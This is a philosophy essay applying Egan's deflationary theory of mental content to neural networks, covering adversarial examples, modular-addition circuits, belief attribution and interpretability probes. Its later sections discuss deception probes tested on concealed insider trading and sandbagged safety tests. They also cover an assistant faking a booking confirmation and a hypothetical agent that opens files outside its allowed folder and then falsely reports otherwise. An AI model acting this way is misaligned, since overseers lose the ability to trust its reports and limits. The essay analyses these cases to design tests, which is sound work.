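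Whether separately trained networks end up with similar overlaps depends on their data. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks that started from different random weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5 per cent of the alterations that fooled one network also fooled another. This rose to 98 per cent when the inputs were strongly correlated, and the arrangements were almost identical. The explanation therefore combines the networks' shared mathematical structure with the facts about the data that produced it, and Egan's theory proper has a place for both.

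Stevinson and colleagues found less clear results when they trained classifiers on real photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. In one example, altering a picture of a truck so that the network labelled it "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The weights of the last layer predicted such side effects best in the least accurate classifier, whose narrow layer represented ten classes with two numbers. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the network labelled only 58.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. With five numbers, the correlation was 0.59 and the accuracy 87.4 per cent. With ten numbers, the correlation was just 0.16.

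Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may even be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small models that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made the models easier to fool, and training them to resist adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of this training and had to estimate superposition indirectly. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on an explanation for adversarial examples. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that a formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the weakness.

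Superposition can't be the whole explanation, because the 2013 experiments also fooled classifiers that had no middle layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

### Did anyone already understand the function?

Facchin's argument depends on the premise that researchers already had a function-theoretic characterization when adversarial examples surprised them. He says they did, because they built classifiers to compute a probability for each label, given a picture. But this describes only the kinds of input and output, so it would also fit a classifier that gave each of ten labels a probability of 0.1, whatever the picture.

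The full list of weights picks out a single function, but nobody already understood that function, just as nobody already understood the one that turned 7 and 9 into 8.55. By Egan's definition, researchers therefore lacked the characterization that Facchin says they had, so their surprise is not evidence against Egan.

Researchers' surprise at adversarial examples does not show that the mathematics left these mistakes out. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers make them too, although people often saw them as a flaw of deep networks. A short calculation is enough to predict them in a linear classifier. Suppose a picture has 784 pixels, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that favours the wrong label moves the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel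 out, and typically move the score by only √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Szegedy and colleagues used a deep network's weights to calculate the most that each of eight layers could magnify a small change. These limits could have been calculated from the weights before anyone thought to do so. Multiplying them gives about 790,000. Such a large limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small one would have ruled them out.

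This defence creates a problem for Egan. If nobody understands the function a classifier computes, her kind of explanation isn't available for classifiers, which Facchin says are among the best models of human visual classification. She could treat remarks such as "this unit detects fur" as placeholders, as she does with similar remarks in early brain research, but researchers may never find a familiar function to replace them.

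She would do better to relax the requirement that the function as a whole be familiar. The account of how overlapping directions make a network easy to fool is a good explanation, even though nobody can name the function the network computes, because people understand a property of that function, namely how its output responds to certain small changes. Relaxing the requirement keeps the explanation mathematical, but it means abandoning the idea that we explain a mechanism by finding its function in a toolbox of familiar ones.

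### A network that adds by turning

Sometimes the whole function is familiar. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied small networks trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the *modulus*. People do this with a modulus of 12 when they work out that six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives the networks' modulus as 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that the networks had learned to add by rotating around a circle.

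The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 5. The numbers from 0 to 4 are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, so 2 is at 144 degrees and 4 is at 288. Adding these angles gives 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 1. This is correct because 2 + 4 = 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

The network can't read angles off a dial, so it works with their sines and cosines and combines them using identities such as

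cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

For 2 and 4, this gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (0.59)(−0.95) = 0.31, which is the cosine of 72 degrees. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/5), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. It can also repeat the calculation on a circle with steps twice as long, where the score is cos(4π(a + b − c)/5), and add the two scores.

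| Possible answer c | Score with steps of 72° | Score with steps of 144° | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The closest wrong answers score 0.31 on the first circle alone, but every wrong answer scores −0.5 when both circles are used. Extra circles are more useful with a modulus of 113, because the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 on a single circle with the shortest steps. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the network as using a set of key frequencies, each corresponding to a circle with a different step.

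The networks first memorised their training examples and did badly on other sums. They began to get new sums right only much later, a change researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism for rotation had been growing gradually, and that the memorised answers then faded. So for much of their training, the networks did not compute the function that people were training them to compute. This is another reason to doubt that the builders of an image classifier know its function just because they chose the task.

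Once a network has learned to add, the description "addition modulo 113" predicts its answers to sums that weren't in its training data, but doesn't show how the network computes them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method of adding angles the "Clock" algorithm, and reports that networks often use a different one, the "Pizza" algorithm, depending on their width and how strongly they use attention (the operation that combines information from different parts of the input).

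The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 216 degrees, and the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the direction of 36 degrees. These directions are opposite, but doubling either angle gives the position of 1. So the network can give the same answer for opposite slices of the circle.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how abstractly we describe their steps. Egan can accept this because her theory proper lists the function and the algorithm separately.

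### Circles for days and months

The same method would answer calendar questions. If Monday is 0 and Saturday is 5, two days after Saturday is 5 + 2 = 7, which is 0 modulo 7, so the answer is Monday. For months the modulus is 12. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that some language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another, and that intervening on these circles changed the models' answers to such questions. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that language models also place ordinary numbers on circles of several sizes and use them for addition.

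Addition modulo 7 and addition modulo 12 are different functions, so by Egan's criterion a mechanism that adds days and one that adds months are different computational mechanisms. But they could share a part that adds angles, which does the same thing whether the angles stand for days or months. Such a part would seem to fit Egan's claim that one computation can serve many contents, as Marr's filter could serve an eye or an ear.

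Researchers could look for such a part by disabling components of a model one at a time. If the same component rotates both circles, disabling it should impair the model's answers about both days and months. Each circle could instead have its own component, and the two could still compute the same function, as the adders in two tills do. That would be enough for Egan's claim, which is about types of mechanism. But a single component that rotated both circles would be a more striking example, because it would have two cognitive contents in the same system.

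Neither result would refute a content realist, who can agree that one computation serves many contents and still say that the contents help to explain the answers. For instance, a natural explanation of why one circle has seven positions is that it represents the days of the week. Egan can reply that the model learned from texts by people who follow a seven-day week. This explains the number of positions without saying that the circle is about anything.

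Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a definition that could apply to the circles. An inner state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The circle for days probably meets these conditions, if the interventions on it show what they appear to show.

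Yetman leaves open whether language models represent only features of text or also features of the wider world. A position on the circle carries information about the word "Saturday" and, because of how people use the word, about the day itself. Moving that position two steps forward leads the model to answer "Monday" on either interpretation. A deflationist can therefore accept that the circle meets Yetman's conditions and still deny that anything in the model determines whether the position is about the word or the day.

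## Beliefs, goals and user intent attributed to AI systems

People who use language models often say that a model knows the capital of Peru, thinks a plan is risky or wants to please them. Some sceptics dismiss all such remarks, arguing that a language model only multiplies matrices and so doesn't believe or want anything.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to this argument and several like it. They use "deflationism" for the view that every attribution of a mind to a language model is a mistake. Egan's deflationism instead concerns what anyone is doing when they attribute content to a person, a frog or a machine. Someone could accept Egan's view and still say that language models have beliefs in the same sense as people do.

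### Multiplying matrices

Egan's work might seem to help the sceptic, because she thinks a theory can explain an ability by naming a function and leaving out what the system's states are about. But she says this of brains too. In the model of eye control with two groups of cells, the feedback they receive is Wx, where x lists the activity of the two groups and the rows of the matrix W are (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6). For the activity (10, −10), the product is

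(6 + 4, −4 − 6) = (10, −10),

so the activity sustains itself and the eyes stay where they are. A matrix multiplication therefore helps to explain how someone keeps looking at a clock. Nobody concludes that the person has no beliefs about the time.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the sceptic's argument works only if the mathematical explanation competes with the one that mentions beliefs and is the better of the two. Most people think a neurophysiological explanation of an action can be true alongside a psychological one. A sceptic who thinks mathematical and psychological explanations compete in language models has to explain why neurophysiological and psychological explanations don't compete in people, or accept that the argument also rules out human beliefs.

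They also doubt that the mathematical explanation is better, because it fits any output whatever. By contrast, suppose a model correctly says that Sally will look for her marble in the basket where she left it, although Anne has moved it. The hypothesis that the model can work out what people believe predicts that it will succeed in other stories too. This is a good criticism of the bare remark that a model multiplies matrices. It doesn't apply to a description of the particular matrices, from which someone could calculate the answer to every story. (As with the image classifiers, having the exact function is not the same as understanding it.)

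Sceptics also say that a model only predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. The training objective specifies what counts as a good answer but not how the model finds one. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it.

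None of this shows that language models have beliefs. A spreadsheet can multiply matrices too.

### What a belief report picks out

Belief needs separate treatment because, unlike a state of early vision, it belongs to a whole person and combines with their other beliefs and desires. In "Belief and Its Linguistic Representation", a chapter of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan (2025) compares reporting a belief with measuring a temperature. A room at 20°C has a property that we locate on a numerical scale, but the property is not itself a number. Likewise, "Ana believes that it is raining" uses the sentence "it is raining" to pick out a complex of causes in Ana, which may lead her to take an umbrella or cancel a picnic. That sentence has a subject and a verb, but the state in Ana need not have parts that correspond to them.

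This account still treats beliefs as causes, a view Egan defended thirty years earlier. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) said that everyday psychology relies on generalizations about what beliefs and desires do. For example, if someone wants something and believes that a certain action is the only way to get it, then, other things being equal, they will take that action. These generalizations don't specify how a brain realizes beliefs and desires, and children can use them by the age of six or seven without knowing how brains work.

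Egan was replying to William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, who had argued that some neural networks contain nothing that could count as a belief. Such a network spreads its information over many connections, so no separate part of it stores, for example, the proposition that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human brains turned out to be like this, there would be no beliefs. Egan answered that something can have a distinct effect at one level of description without being a distinct part at a lower level. Her example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, is a poor one because geneticists can point to a single change in the DNA. A traffic jam is a better example, because it can make someone late even though no component of any car is the jam.

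Researchers who fail to find one place where a language model stores a belief have not shown that the model lacks it.

A system can behave like a believer without having beliefs. Egan imagines a robot that acts just like a person because Martian scientists are moving its limbs and speech organs by remote control. People could predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, but the behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own. Similarly, a "chatbot" whose replies came from clerks in an office would have no opinions, even if the replies were sensible. A language model differs from both because its replies depend on its own internal processing. To have beliefs on Egan's account, it would also need states that play the right causal roles.

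The 2025 book adds a social element. As Orlandi explains, Egan thinks people enforce everyday psychology as well as use it. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that everyday psychology lets us judge behaviour as rational and shape it to meet standards of rationality, which makes behaviour more predictable. For example, someone who says that a bridge is unsafe and then drives across it will probably have to explain themselves. Developers also train models not to contradict themselves, but they do it by adjusting the model's weights, whereas a person can hear the criticism and change what they do.

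Orlandi objects that a belief report must do more than pick out some complex of causes, since believing that it is raining differs from hoping that it is. Egan can reply that "believes" and "hopes" pick out different causal roles, since someone who only hopes for rain still waters the garden. Orlandi also asks why the sentence "it is raining" should pick out the causes of taking an umbrella instead of the causes of uncontrollable laughter. A realist would say that the believer bears a substantive relation to a representation of the rain. Egan could answer that we choose the sentence based on the mental state's typical causes and effects, which explains why they match.

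The comparison with temperature is weaker on another point. Orlandi finds it unclear what corresponds to switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* quotes Egan's suggestion that different contents can pick out the same inner state in physically identical twins on different planets. For a single believer, rewording might be like changing units, as when we say that a customer "wants a refund" or "would like their money back". But unlike a conversion of units, switching from "the customer wants a refund" to "the message is a complaint" changes which cases count as mistakes.

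### How much would a language model need?

Yetman argues that inner representations drive some of what language models do, and that memorised answers can't account for all of their behaviour. He takes no position on whether these representations amount to beliefs. David Chalmers goes further in a 2025 paper on what he calls *propositional interpretability*, interpreting a system in terms of attitudes such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. One of his aims is "thought logging", a running record of such attitudes in an AI system.

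Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for deciding whether a model's inner state is belief-like. The state should be accurate on subjects we would expect the model to be informed about. It should be coherent, so that a model that treats a claim as true treats its negation as false. It should work uniformly across subjects, so a state that separated true from false statements about cities but not about animals would fail this standard. Finally, the model should use the state to produce its answers.

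Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) think there is good evidence that language models have inner representations, on each of the main philosophical theories of representation. To have beliefs and desires, a system also needs stable dispositions to act. For example, a person who wants to win a game keeps trying to win when someone rephrases the instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein found models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of such dispositions. Since then, agents that pursue a task for hours have provided much more behaviour to test.

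They also consider Grace Helton's argument that a real belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model can respond to corrections and examples within a conversation, even though its weights usually stay fixed after training. That may be enough for it to have beliefs that last as long as the conversation.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism" about language models. They treat people's natural tendency to attribute beliefs and desires to these models as evidence that the models have them, though other evidence could defeat it, as it does for a simple chatbot such as ELIZA. They allow the attribution if the model meets the conditions of some plausible and metaphysically undemanding account of belief, but they are cautious about attributing consciousness, which is much more demanding.

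Their example of an undemanding account comes from Fodor. On this account, a system believes something if it has an inner state with the right causal powers and content. They call such a state an "F-belief" and regard it as a real kind of mental state, though human belief may involve more. This account demands less than one that requires consciousness, but it still treats content as a property that the inner state really has, which Egan denies. Her account would be easier for a model to satisfy, because it requires only states with suitable causes and effects, which we then pick out with sentences.

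Many sceptics base their arguments on AI systems' failures. A student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's probably hasn't learned arithmetic, and language models have made mistakes that suggest something similar. In one old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died.

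One reply is that people make errors of the same kind. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark. Other failures reflect how a model receives its input. A model may have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". So one failure proves little, but a pattern of failures can still be good evidence that a model lacks an ability, as it is for a student.

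### A direction for refunds

Suppose a shop's chat assistant runs on a language model. Researchers sort the messages it receives by whether the customer wants a refund. After each message, they record the list of numbers, or *activations*, at one layer of the model, and they look for a direction that separates the two groups. Egan grants that finding a vehicle in the brain means looking for such an experimental variable, and the same is true here.

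To use invented numbers and only two dimensions, let the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8). If a message produces the activations h = (5, 5), its score is the dot product

h·d = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.

The researchers call the direction active when the score is above 4. They can remove it by subtracting the part of h that lies along d:

h − (h·d)d = (5, 5) − 7(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered numbers.

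Before the direction is removed, the assistant sends a refund form in 90 of 100 conversations with customers who want one. Afterwards it does so in 20. Removing a random direction instead only lowers the number to 89, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

The researchers also check how well the direction tracks what customers want. Of 1,000 messages, half come from customers who want a refund. The direction is active for 450 of those and for 50 of the others. Yetman measures this kind of relation by *mutual information*,

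I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Without looking at the model, whether a customer wants a refund is as uncertain as a coin toss, or 1 bit. If we know whether the direction is active, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the direction carries 0.53 bits of information about the customer's wish.

Egan's theory proper would include the dot product, its effect on the reply, these correlations, and the fact that customers who write such messages are usually glad to get the form. Together, these explain why the assistant is useful without any claim that the direction represents something.

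The direction will also correlate with other things, which makes room for different glosses:

- the user wants a refund;
- the message is a complaint;
- a refund is the usual next step.

A designer who wants the assistant to serve customers might prefer the first, a manager counting unhappy customers the second, and an engineer trying to predict the next reply the third.

### Messages that separate the descriptions

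The researchers don't have to leave the choice to taste. They can write messages for which the three descriptions give different answers.

| Message | User wants a refund? | Complaint? | Refund the usual next step? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A contented customer returns a duplicate gift in time and asks for the money | yes | no | yes |
| A customer is furious about a leaking kettle and wants one that works | no | yes | no |
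| A customer politely asks for money back on a sale item that the shop never refunds | yes | no | no |
| The shop has cancelled an order, and the customer still hopes to receive the item | no | no | yes |

If the direction is active only for the first and third messages, it follows the customer's wish. If it is active only for the first and fourth, it follows the shop's usual practice. It might also follow none of the three, in which case the original label was wrong.

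Suppose the direction is active when a user wants a refund. It could still be responding to certain words, so the researchers test it on a hint ("I've had it three days and I won't be keeping it") and on a request to translate "I want a refund" into French. If the direction is active for the hint and inactive for the translation, it isn't just detecting the word "refund".

The direction might also be closer to a plan than to information about the customer. Philosophers distinguish states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, from states that are supposed to make the world fit them, such as intentions. To test which kind of state the direction resembles, the researchers instruct the assistant never to give refunds. If the direction remains active while the assistant refuses, "the user wants a refund" describes it better than "send the form".

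Even this would not make the active direction a belief. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, its score should fall when a customer writes "I don't want a refund", and it should work for train tickets as well as kettles. Egan's generalizations suggest a further test, because a belief leads to different actions when combined with different aims. If the assistant learns that the shop now gives vouchers to people who want refunds, the same direction should lead it to offer a voucher.

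These experiments could answer many questions, and realists and deflationists should agree about the results, but they would still disagree about a customer who is only pretending to want a refund. If a mystery shopper types exactly what a sincere customer typed, the model goes through the same states and sends the same form. The model has made a mistake about the shopper if the direction means that the user wants a refund, but not if it means that the message expresses a wish for one. Experiments on the model alone can't determine which content is correct, because the two conversations differ only in the mind of the person typing.

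A realist might look at the training history, as Shea does for the rat. If the developers rewarded replies that customers later rated highly, replies succeeded because customers really wanted refunds. If they rewarded replies that looked right to staff reading transcripts, replies succeeded because of how the message read. Researchers could find out which replies were rewarded, so the realist has a principled way to choose between the two interpretations. Deflationists can accept that this history explains how the direction came to have its effects, but they deny that it also settles what the direction is about.

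### What experiments on real models have found

The refund experiment is imaginary, but researchers have done similar ones. They train a *probe*, a small separate program, to read some feature from a model's activations. As with the face cells, a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the rest of the system uses it, so researchers also change the activations and check how the model's behavior changes.

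Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a well-known case from 2022, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. The model learned to produce legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

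The probe might have recovered the board position by reading the list of moves from the activations and working out the position itself. To rule this out, researchers have to edit the activations so that the probe classifies a black square as white, then check whether the model's next moves fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein take such interventions as strong evidence that the model itself uses the information. The model also played equally well after one of the four possible opening moves when the researchers had left all games with that opening out of its training, which memorised games can't explain.

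Othello is an unusually easy case because its rules determine exactly which position follows from a list of moves, whereas nothing comparable determines what a user wants. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. Changing the activations along the directions they found changed the model's answers. This result is similar to the refund case and has the same limit. A model can learn how people of a certain age tend to write, so the probe, and perhaps the model, will get the age wrong for a 60-year-old who writes like a teenager.

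Probes for truth have been less reliable. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones could fail on negated versions of those statements. This violates their coherence requirement and suggests that the probes had found something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect deception in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one of their probes on pairs of examples, one with instructions to be honest and the other with instructions to be deceptive. They then tested it on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. When they set the probe to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, it detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

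Despite those impressive figures, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them will also flag about 999 of the honest ones, so fewer than one in eleven of its alarms will be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence. The label also needs the same care as the refund direction, because a probe trained on instructions to deceive might respond to an intention to mislead, to the topic of deception, or to a conflict between the answer and other information in the model. Testing the probe on an honest summary of a spy novel would help to distinguish these possibilities, since the summary involves the topic without the intention.

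### Do goals become unreal?

If goals belong to a gloss, one might worry less about an AI system with a dangerous goal. In a passage Chirimuuta quotes, Egan says that if science can explain our abilities, "such notions as representation and content will eventually drop out of the account". According to New Books Network's summary, Egan's book holds that representational glosses are indispensable in everyday psychology but that we shouldn't take them literally.

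Egan's view differs from fictionalism because she holds that a report of a goal picks out real causes and can be true relative to a gloss. Similarly, a pan of oil at 200°C will burn someone even though people invented the Celsius scale. Egan told Chirimuuta that we don't have to choose between the scientific picture of people and the everyday one.

In an AI system, the relevant causes would show up as persistence. Suppose an assistant is asked to book a table at a particular restaurant. The website is down, so it telephones. The line is busy, so it waits and tries again. If a friend books the table first, it stops. Saying that the assistant has the goal of getting the table booked summarizes this behaviour and lets us predict what it will do if the telephone fails too. A deflationist can rely on that prediction as much as a realist can.

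A realist about goals and someone who cares about safety differ when several descriptions of a system's goal fit its behavior. An assistant might have the goal of getting a table booked, or of getting the user to say that the table is booked. These goals would lead to different behavior if the assistant could obtain the user's thanks by sending a false confirmation, so someone who cares about safety should test that case. If two descriptions agreed about everything the system would do in any situation, a realist could still ask which goal it really had, but the answer would make no difference to how dangerous the system was.

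### A false report in a test

A developer might withhold a model because it seemed deceptive in safety tests. Calling the model deceptive makes claims about what it did and also chooses a way to describe that behavior. A hypothetical test illustrates how to separate the two.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program using only the files in one folder, but according to its log, it opened a password file elsewhere. The agent writes in its final report, "I used only the files in the folder." What the agent opened and what it wrote are facts about its behaviour. The report is also false, given what its words mean in English, whether or not the agent believes anything. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly distinguish the meaning of a model's outputs from the model's psychology. A person can recite French sentences phonetically without knowing French, so what the sentences mean is a separate question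 from what the speaker thinks.

The claim "The agent deceived us" goes further, because it implies that the agent aimed to make the reader believe something false. The agent might instead have produced the sort of sentence that usually ends such reports, or lost track of which files it had opened. Researchers could run the test many times with two changes.

| Description | Agent learns that the reader has the full log | Researchers remind the agent which files it opened |
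| --- | --- | --- |
| It was concealing what it did | fewer false reports | false reports continue |
| It was repeating a standard ending | no change | no change |
| It had lost track | no change | fewer false reports |

Researchers could also look for an inner state that depends on whether the reader can check the report, then remove that state to see whether the false reports stop. If they stop, the state is part of the mechanism that produces them. A realist will say that the state represents the reader as unable to check. A deflationist needs to say only that the state normally occurs when the reader can't check, and that it makes a false report more likely.

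Either of them could decide to withhold the model on this evidence, and would have reason to use the word "deceived" in explaining why. That word would lead people to expect more false reports where nobody can check them, while "lost track" would suggest that a reminder is enough.
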